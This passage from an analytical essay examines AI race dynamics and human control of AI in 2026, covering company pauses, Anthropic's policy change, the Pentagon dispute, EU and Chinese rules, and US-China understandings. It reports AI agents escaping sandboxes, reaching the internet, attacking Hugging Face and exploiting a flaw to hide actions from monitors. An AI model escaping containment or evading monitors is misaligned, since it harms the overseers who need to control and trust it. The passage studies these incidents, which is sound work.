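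*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this objection some support. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it exposed the player to a private risk that built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind helped to explain unsafe choices, which did not come from attitudes to risk alone. But directors and governments have more at stake and more time to think than people in an experiment. The player's accidents also couldn't harm the opponent, so the experiment tests *b* and *k* but not *x*.

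### What verification can do

Verification lets each side check whether the other has kept its precautions. This can raise *p* in the assurance game, but it doesn't change either side's best choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by removing review even when the rival is certain to keep it.

If the contest continues, verification limits how long a company can collect *b*. Suppose the payoffs in the first game are monthly, and the contest has a 10% chance of ending after each month. Each company keeps review until it discovers that the other has stopped, then removes its own for good. A company that secretly stops review gets 2 a month until its rival finds out and −3 a month afterwards. Stopping benefits the company only if it stays hidden for at least nine months.

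A rival has to verify that the company's human reviewers actually check the AI's actions. A company could keep a reviewer who approves everything, which would take little time and satisfy an inspector who only checked that someone had approved each action. An inspector could learn more by planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

Faster verification can also make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can't be sure whether their rival would ever stop. If news of a stop travels quickly, each firm can keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped, but if both wait, neither stops. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, yet both can still stop at once if the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. With a shorter delay, each firm prefers to wait for confirmation,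 so they race unless the delay is below about 0.56 units. Stopping first then becomes worthwhile because a willing rival follows almost immediately.

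## Company restraint under rivalry between the United States and China

In the game models, a rival's progress can lead a company or state to drop precautions it would prefer to keep. People often apply this reasoning to the United States and China, and conclude that restraint is too risky for American AI companies. The events of 2026 are a partial test of this reasoning. If the rivalry had weakened voluntary restraint, companies that dropped a limit should have cited China, and companies under the same pressure should rarely have adopted new limits.

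| Case in 2026 | What happened to the restraint | Stated reason | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | It dropped a promise to pause if it lacked safeguards | If one developer pauses, less careful ones set the pace | Other AI developers |
| Defence department and Anthropic, March | Anthropic kept its limits on military use, and the department excluded its products | A model that refuses a task could cost lives in an operation | None |
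| OpenAI, August | It paused some training and some internal use | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a new model's hacking skills | None |
| OpenAI, September | It paused training and internal use for 11 days | A research model got onto the internet | None |
| DeepSeek, October | It described an experimental agent that needs less supervision | Users lack the attention to manage many tasks | None |

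### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, Anthropic set capability thresholds and promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached one. For example, a model needed better protection against misuse and theft if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect in May 2025, set out what the company would do if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) if it couldn't protect them from theft. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security measures were in place.

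Semafor describes Anthropic's old promise as a binary trigger, but a footnote already made it depend partly on what rivals did. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

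Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

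Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

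These conditions resemble two cases in the game models, the leader with time to spare and the assurance game. Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive. Suppose Anthropic and three other companies are all about to build highly capable models. Two of the others publish convincing evidence of safety, and the third publishes nothing. Anthropic has no lead and can't tell whether the third company is careful, so it has not promised to delay in this case.

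Most of Anthropic's additions concern disclosure. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and each report must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create the risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve the report. In a list of the policy's revisions, Anthropic (2026) notes that it remains free to pause when it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, and stating it gives rivals and the public no commitment to rely on.

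In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gives a wider set of reasons. It says its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also blames an "anti-regulatory political climate" and says the strictest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest standard of security for model weights to be "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would still have faced the ambiguous thresholds and the difficulty of achieving the strictest safeguards.

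Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on rivals. Futurism quotes him telling TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The competitor in City AM's headline, *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, is another American company. Anthropic's policy mentions only competitors and other developers, without naming a country, so a Chinese developer could be among them. Because the second condition requires strong precautions from every competitor, one careless laboratory in China would be enough to release Anthropic from it.

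The change affected future models more than current ones. Anthropic gave up a promise, but said it would maintain or improve the protections it already had. The loss still matters because the promise was meant to hold when keeping it would be hard.

### The defence department's demand

Anthropic came under pressure from a customer in its dispute with the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful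 purposes.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the attack. Anthropic was therefore asking for a limit on autonomy in use, which makes this case more relevant to human control than a pause in training. The department, not Anthropic, would have to observe the limit because it would operate the system.

On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for the department's contracts, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. His orders relied on two laws that let the department exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". The exclusion affects more than the $200 million contract because it also restricts contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each order in a different court.

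It won the first case. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that the department had misused one of the laws, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. The court permanently blocked that order.

It lost the second on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other order by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this order is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or manipulate it, and the majority held that the person need not be hostile. The dissenting judge thought that this law required malicious intent too.

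According to Steptoe, the majority relied on evidence that Claude had declined to help some researchers at a government agency and that Anthropic had objected that an operation the department might carry out would breach Claude's terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also found that Anthropic's training could constrain the department's operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The department may have treated Claude's refusals as a risk because an operator can change a rule in the harness but can't easily remove a refusal that the developer has trained into the model.

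Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary dated 13 November, reports that Anthropic has challenged the second ruling. The department can keep excluding Anthropic's products unless the challenge succeeds.

Anthropic did not abandon its limits under this pressure, but other companies have now seen that keeping such limits can lead to exclusion. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A customer this large also has more power when a competing supplier will accept its terms. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, the department could not get a model without it by excluding one of them.

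### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, by contrast, added restraints in the same year. On 7 August, it said it would slow the development of Astra, then an unreleased model, until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay, and it also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

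OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account eleven days later. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, it had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

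The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and misconfigurations before resuming.

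Outsiders could not fully confirm that the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches by 22 October. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training and when to resume it.

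OpenAI also shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. This went further than the training pauses in one respect, because withholding a product means giving up its sales.

Anthropic did not match OpenAI's August pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, Anthropic's own models had broken into real organisations during tests, which the company blamed mainly on the test setup. Axios adds that the leading companies had all signed a letter on "pacing" the frontier, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

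In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A call for everyone to slow down is consistent with the policy Anthropic adopted in February, under which it will wait for safety if its competitors do. Making such a call requires little sacrifice, so the letter and the essay are weaker evidence of restraint than the training time OpenAI gave up.

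### Where the pauses applied and what they cost

OpenAI's pauses mainly restricted training and the company's own use of its models. During the September pause, its researchers could not use their most capable agents, which limited AI autonomy, but only inside the company. Reports of that pause do not mention any interruption to public products.

Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a handful of partners. OpenAI acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that this will also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems. The restriction narrows what most users can get the model to do, but it doesn't make an agent stop sooner or ask for approval more often. Astra's safeguards also include monitoring that can halt potentially unauthorised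 activity, which limits autonomy more directly.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in 2026, so users now approve fewer individual actions. Companies thus loosened control over routine work in the same year that they tightened control over the training of their strongest models. These policies are compatible if a classifier catches more dangerous commands than a tired user does, as Anthropic's experiment suggests.

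OpenAI also aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its new monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that took two actions a minute could take 120 more in that hour before anyone stopped it. But the default is sound, because staff should pause the activity if they are unsure.

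OpenAI gives no dollar figure for what it calls the "great cost and delays" of its new security standards, but it estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If a company had 100 units of computing for running its models and monitored everything they did, about 83 units would go to the work itself and 17 to monitoring. The company would lose about a sixth of its output, equivalent to about 61 days of work a year.

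OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If computing is the bottleneck, permanent monitoring could slow a company's work more over a year than both pauses did. The effect on OpenAI is smaller than this comparison suggests, because it doesn't monitor everything it runs and says the overhead varies a great deal. Still, a rival that skipped monitoring could get up to 20% more work from the same machines for as long as the difference lasted. Competition may therefore put more pressure on companies to cut continuous monitoring than to avoid occasional pauses.

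### Arguments from rivalry in both countries

US officials insist that the country must stay ahead of China. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Catherine Thorbecke describes the familiar form of this argument, which is that if Silicon Valley doesn't build the most powerful systems, someone else will, probably China. She rejects it, arguing that China already has burdensome AI regulations, so American lawmakers can't credibly use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

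The argument against restraint is stronger the longer a restraint lasts relative to the American lead. Thorbecke suggests that Chinese systems may be only months behind. If the gap were six months, pauses that stopped all American progress for a total of 25 days would use up about a seventh of it. OpenAI's pauses stopped only part of one company's progress. A year-long American pause could eliminate the lead if Chinese developers carried on. The argument supports seeking China's agreement before a long pause, but gives little reason to avoid a short one to repair a sandbox.

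Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating. Thorbecke cites a Reuters report in which Xu said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". He also acknowledged a need for balance.

Xu has a point that weaker models are less likely to cause the most serious incidents, and a developer may not take seriously a problem it has never encountered. But Chinese developers don't have to speed up to encounter this problem. The American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a security test. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-authored a paper warning that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways. Chinese developers could also study the American incidents instead of waiting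 for their own.

Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A country that is behind has reason to be suspicious of a pause proposed by the country ahead, since a pause could preserve that country's lead. Beijing's objection is partly about who would gain from slowing down, which doesn't settle whether the danger exists. Chinese leaders do not reject all of the warnings, and President Xi Jinping has himself said that people must keep AI under control.

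Chinese developers are building more autonomous agents. *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, describes a "super-agent" design that DeepSeek announced on 31 October. The agent would monitor information continuously, run several tasks at once and act with less human supervision. DeepSeek argues that human attention has become the bottleneck because users have to switch between conversations, track progress and give instructions.

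DeepSeek already uses an agent internally that can start work without anyone addressing it. When an employee mentions a software problem in a group chat, the agent can detect it, try to reproduce the fault and look for a fix. With most coding agents, a person decides when work begins, but a passing remark can start this one, so an employee may not know that it is running. People would spend more of their time reviewing results, which gives them fewer chances to catch an irreversible action before it happens. DeepSeek stresses that the design is an engineering experiment and not yet part of its products.

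Even without foreign rivals, a Chinese company would have plenty of reasons to offer an agent that saves its users time. DeepSeek's stated reason does not involve the United States, and China Daily describes competition among Chinese developers. Moonshot released a model that it says is better at long agent tasks, and MiniMax released one that it says cuts the cost of such tasks by 70%. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

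### Separating competition from other causes

The public record contains little evidence that companies dropped restraints directly because of China. Rivalry between the United States and China could still weaken restraint indirectly. If a government avoids regulation because it fears falling behind, its companies compete without common rules, and each may drop precautions to keep up with the others. Such a company would truthfully name a domestic competitor as its reason, even though foreign rivalry had contributed to the lack of rules.

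Anthropic's post offers some support for this. It says policy has shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", with little progress on safety at the federal level. But Anthropic had just dropped a promise, so it had an interest in blaming circumstances, and a government may oppose regulation for reasons unrelated to China. Demonstrating the indirect effect would require evidence that officials rejected particular safety rules because of Chinese competition, and that a company then weakened a precaution those rules would have required.

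The military dispute helps to distinguish the two kinds of rivalry. A Chinese company could hardly have won a Pentagon contract for the kind of work Claude did, so any competitor for Anthropic's contract would almost certainly have been American or from an allied country. Military competition with China may have made the department want fewer limits, but the reason the court accepted was that Claude might be unreliable in an operation.

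Politics may also have played a part, but the two courts disagreed about this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. Mondaq reports that the appeals court, which was considering the other order, attributed that order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no connection with the company's public statements. Both cases rested on the same facts and record. Press accounts are unlikely to settle the question of motive when judges who have studied the evidence disagree about it.

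Revenue is even harder to separate from competition. A pause delays sales even without a rival, but many customers would then wait and buy later. If there is a rival, some would leave for good. Anthropic has also prepared to sell shares to the public, which gives it another reason to keep releasing models. Its policy doesn't show how much it was concerned about losing customers and how much about less careful companies taking the lead. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* raises the same doubt about OpenAI and suggests that commercial pressure will be the real test of its pause.

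Better safeguards most plausibly explain some changes. Anthropic had measurements to support its switch to auto mode, although it made them itself. OpenAI's decision to restart training after 11 days is harder to interpret. The company found specific flaws and fixed them, which fits its account, but a company worried about its rivals would also want to finish repairs quickly. The decision would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published beforehand which tests it had to pass to restart.

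The cases are evidence that companies can restrain themselves voluntarily despite rivalry. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic kept its military limits after losing access to an important customer. The cases are also consistent with competition mainly threatening open-ended promises. OpenAI's pauses were short and followed incidents that had already embarrassed it, and it could end them whenever it chose. Anthropic's old promise could have stopped its training for an unknown period while others continued. This comparison covers only two companies in a single year, and most of the explanations came from the companies themselves.

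A stronger test would use records of when companies loosened their limits on agents, such as how long they may run or which actions need approval. Researchers could compare those dates with when rivals released models, separating American from Chinese ones, and when the companies completed their own safety tests. Competition would be the likelier cause if companies usually loosened limits soon after a rival's release and before any new safety result, whereas the companies' own explanation would be more convincing if they did so after a safety result, regardless of what rivals had done.

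## Government rules and agreements on human control

A company can end a voluntary restraint at any time, but a law binds every company in its market, so if the law is enforced, none of them loses business there by obeying it. Agreements between states are weaker because no authority can enforce them on both sides. By the end of 2026, the European Union, China and the United States all had rules or agreements on human control of AI. These mostly let developers and commanders decide how long a system may run and which of its actions need approval.

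### Civilian rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) has the most detailed rules. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring, policing and running power grids. The company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing when it behaves oddly, and overriding or reversing its output. The people overseeing it also need a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents because a sudden stop can leave linked changes half finished.

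The article requires approval only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two qualified people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. In all other cases, the amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen 2,000 job applications overnight and email the rejected candidates. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a recruiter must be able to override any rejection and stop the agent. But the article doesn't require the recruiter to read an application before the agent sends a rejection, or limit how many applications the agent can process alone. The recruiter could have every power Article 14 requires and still arrive in the morning after the emails have gone out. EU data protection law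 separately restricts decisions about people made entirely by software.

In most high-risk fields, the builder checks its own system against the EU AI Act before selling it. An outside assessor must check some biometric systems and regulated products. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. National authorities can demand documents, order a system off the market and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

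The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. Those for listed uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028. Even then, an agent won't be high-risk just because it runs for a long time with broad access. Ordinary coding agents and systems solely for military use fall outside the category.

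The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, describes a policy on AI agents that China's cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry issued in May 2026. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It says developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final decision.

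A duty to "improve" sets no minimum, so a developer could comply and still block very little. "Final decision" could mean that a user approves each payment, or that a user can cancel one after the agent has made it. Under the looser reading, DeepSeek's internal agent, which can start work because of a remark in a group chat, might comply if it told employees what it was doing and let them stop it.

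China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety that could settle such questions. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first. With recent incidents in mind, Wang Lihong of the cyberspace regulator called on 1 September for particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. China relies on developers' own duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

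Chinese regulators can also make companies delay releases. In 2023, developers held back their chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules for generative AI. The delay applied to all of them, so no Chinese company fell behind another by waiting.

The United States has relied on voluntary measures. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that lets developers voluntarily submit certain frontier models for government review before release. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that has no legal force. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee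 of each company's board.

| | EU, Article 14 | China's May 2026 policy | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | No fixed limit | No fixed limit reported | No fixed limit reported |
| Operating duration | No fixed limit | No fixed limit reported | No fixed limit reported |
| Approval | Two people confirm a remote biometric match | Users keep the final decision | Left to the company's controls |
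| Return of control | People can override the system and stop it safely | Developers can intervene, block and recover | Left to the company's controls |
| Who checks | Usually the builder, then national authorities | Regulators, through standards and testing | An external auditor and a board committee |

An auditor under the accord could check whether a company follows its own controls, but the company could pass even if those controls let an agent run for a week without a human decision.

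Lawmakers have some reason not to set a maximum operating duration for AI agents, since a single limit would be too strict for some and too loose for others. A rule about irreversible actions would work better. For instance, it could require a person's approval for any payment above a certain size, however long the agent had been running.

### Directive 3000.09

Delays from human review are most harmful in combat, where a few seconds can be fatal. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the defence department's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

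The directive addresses operating duration more directly than the civilian rules do. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator before continuing. Operators need clear information about what the weapon is doing and a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off. The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and again after changes.

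Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend a base or ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

A commander can satisfy the directive without approving every strike. For example, a commander might send 20 drones to destroy air-defence radars in an area of 50 square kilometres over the next three hours. If a person had to approve every strike, each drone would have to send a picture of the radar it found and wait for a reply. Under the directive, the commander can make the judgement beforehand by studying the area, choosing the type of target and setting the time limit. The drones can then attack without further approval.

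The difference matters if something changes. If a civilian airport in the area turns on a radar after two hours, a person who approves each strike has a chance to recognise it as civilian. The commander who made the decision at the start doesn't know about the radar, so the airport's safety depends on the drone recognising it or on an operator who happens to be watching.

An operator sometimes can't approve every strike. If 40 drones will reach a base within two minutes and the operator needs ten seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge only 12. The other 28 will get through unless the response to them is automatic. A planned attack on a building that has stood in the same place for years doesn't have this time pressure. The "appropriate" level of judgement should therefore depend on how much time there is, and the directive allows for this. But it doesn't say which level fits which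 situation, so a commander who wants more speed can argue for less review.

Campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says the directive falls far short of that standard. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons entirely. But "meaningful" needs a definition as much as "appropriate" does. An operator with two seconds to approve each strike formally controls every strike but probably understands few of them.

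### Pressure to change the directive

Section 3 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, required the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

The memorandum gives conflicting guidance on what the update should do. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says AI systems in the field should be "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum replaces a Biden administration memorandum, and describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed. These aims can conflict when a control takes time to use.

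According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum also orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. The defence department had already excluded Anthropic's products after a dispute over such restrictions. If suppliers can't set their own limits, the directive matters more, because any protection that its update removes would be hard to restore through a contract.

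In April 2026, the military approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, but did not announce it. According to Bloomberg, whose reporters read the document, the doctrine says that a person now starts each action and that the military expects to move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

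A person who only monitors may be too late to stop a mistake once a missile is in flight. But the passage comes from a chapter about the future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and says commanders remain responsible for the effects of their operations. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

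Congress could write a firmer rule into law but has not. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) describes two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military and to protect soldiers' skills. Neither had passed by late November. Protecting skills is a sensible aim because officers who rarely choose targets themselves may struggle to judge a machine's choice. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators.

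### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a new command for autonomous weapons under a four-star officer. He said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He was referring mainly to the slow process of buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A preparatory team, Project Agincourt, will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop weapons quickly. It will test the weapons in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

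The war in Ukraine is the main argument for moving quickly to autonomous weapons. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. This figure shows that cheap drones matter, but not that they work better without human approval, since people fly many of them by remote control.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's schedule, dated 30 November, for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress passes no legislation, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

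Sources disagree on whether Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. Vincent writes that it must. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate must confirm the commander either way. A Senate defence bill includes a similar command with narrower purchasing powers, though the House had not adopted it.

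Setting up the command does not change Directive 3000.09. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention human judgement or approval. The directive's testing rules will probably be hard to follow at that pace. A team that changes a drone's software every week would have to repeat tests every week, and the Army already wants several kinds of autonomous weapon in the field by the 2028 fiscal year. Combat can reveal faults that exercises miss, but testing should establish whether a weapon picks the wrong targets before it is used in combat.

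### Understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China have made three statements about human control of AI. In one, made in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It was fairly easy to agree on because it covers only that decision, which neither side has an obvious reason to hand to a machine. It doesn't cover the software that warns of an incoming attack, which could strongly influence a president who has only minutes to decide.

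The next step was about communication. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

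Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him stating three different rules. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

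The rules would have very different effects. A rule about "any" decision would cover even software that plans supply truck routes. A rule about "major military actions" would exclude that software, but might require a person's involvement throughout an attack. If the rule covers only the launch of an operation, a general could order an attack and let machines choose every target after that.

China's account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff, 2026). Xi's proposal does not mention weapons. It is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it.

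According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. The only public evidence for its wording is therefore one interview with a treasury secretary, who has no military authority. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no further detail. An unwritten understanding can still be useful if it leads to talks about a written one, but for now neither side has an agreed text to cite if the other breaks the agreement.

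### What "major" and "involved" leave open

The word "major" could refer to the size of an action, its target or its consequences. An attack by 500 drones is presumably major. If 500 drones each decide separately to attack one vehicle, each action is small, but the total damage may be the same. A single interceptor shooting down an airliner by mistake is a small action, but it could start a war. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity might not count as a military action if an intelligence agency carries it out.

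People can also be "involved" to very different degrees. In the earlier example of drones hunting radars, the person might

- approve every strike
- watch the drones and be able to call them back
- set the area, the type of target and the time limit, then leave
- write general rules months earlier that the drones still follow.

All four fit Bessent's words. The third could also satisfy Directive 3000.09, so the United States might comply with the Shenzhen understanding without changing anything. China could make a similar argument about its own forces.

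Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions are left to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations, remaining involved but deciding very little. Liao also says that few people have worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war, and that governments should do this before such an error happens.

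Scenarios like these would help negotiators more than another general principle. For the airport radar, the swarm of 500 and the interceptor, they could agree what a person has to see and decide before the weapon fires. Each side would probably reserve the right to defend itself automatically against fast attacks. An agreement could allow that and still require approval for strikes on fixed targets in the other side's territory, where a delay of a few minutes would do much less harm.

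The American targeting doctrine cites rivals' advances as a reason for complete autonomy, which makes it hard to accept Bessent's statement that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition". If the two sides are in an assurance game, the understanding will hold only if each is confident that the other is complying with it.

### Checking a software setting

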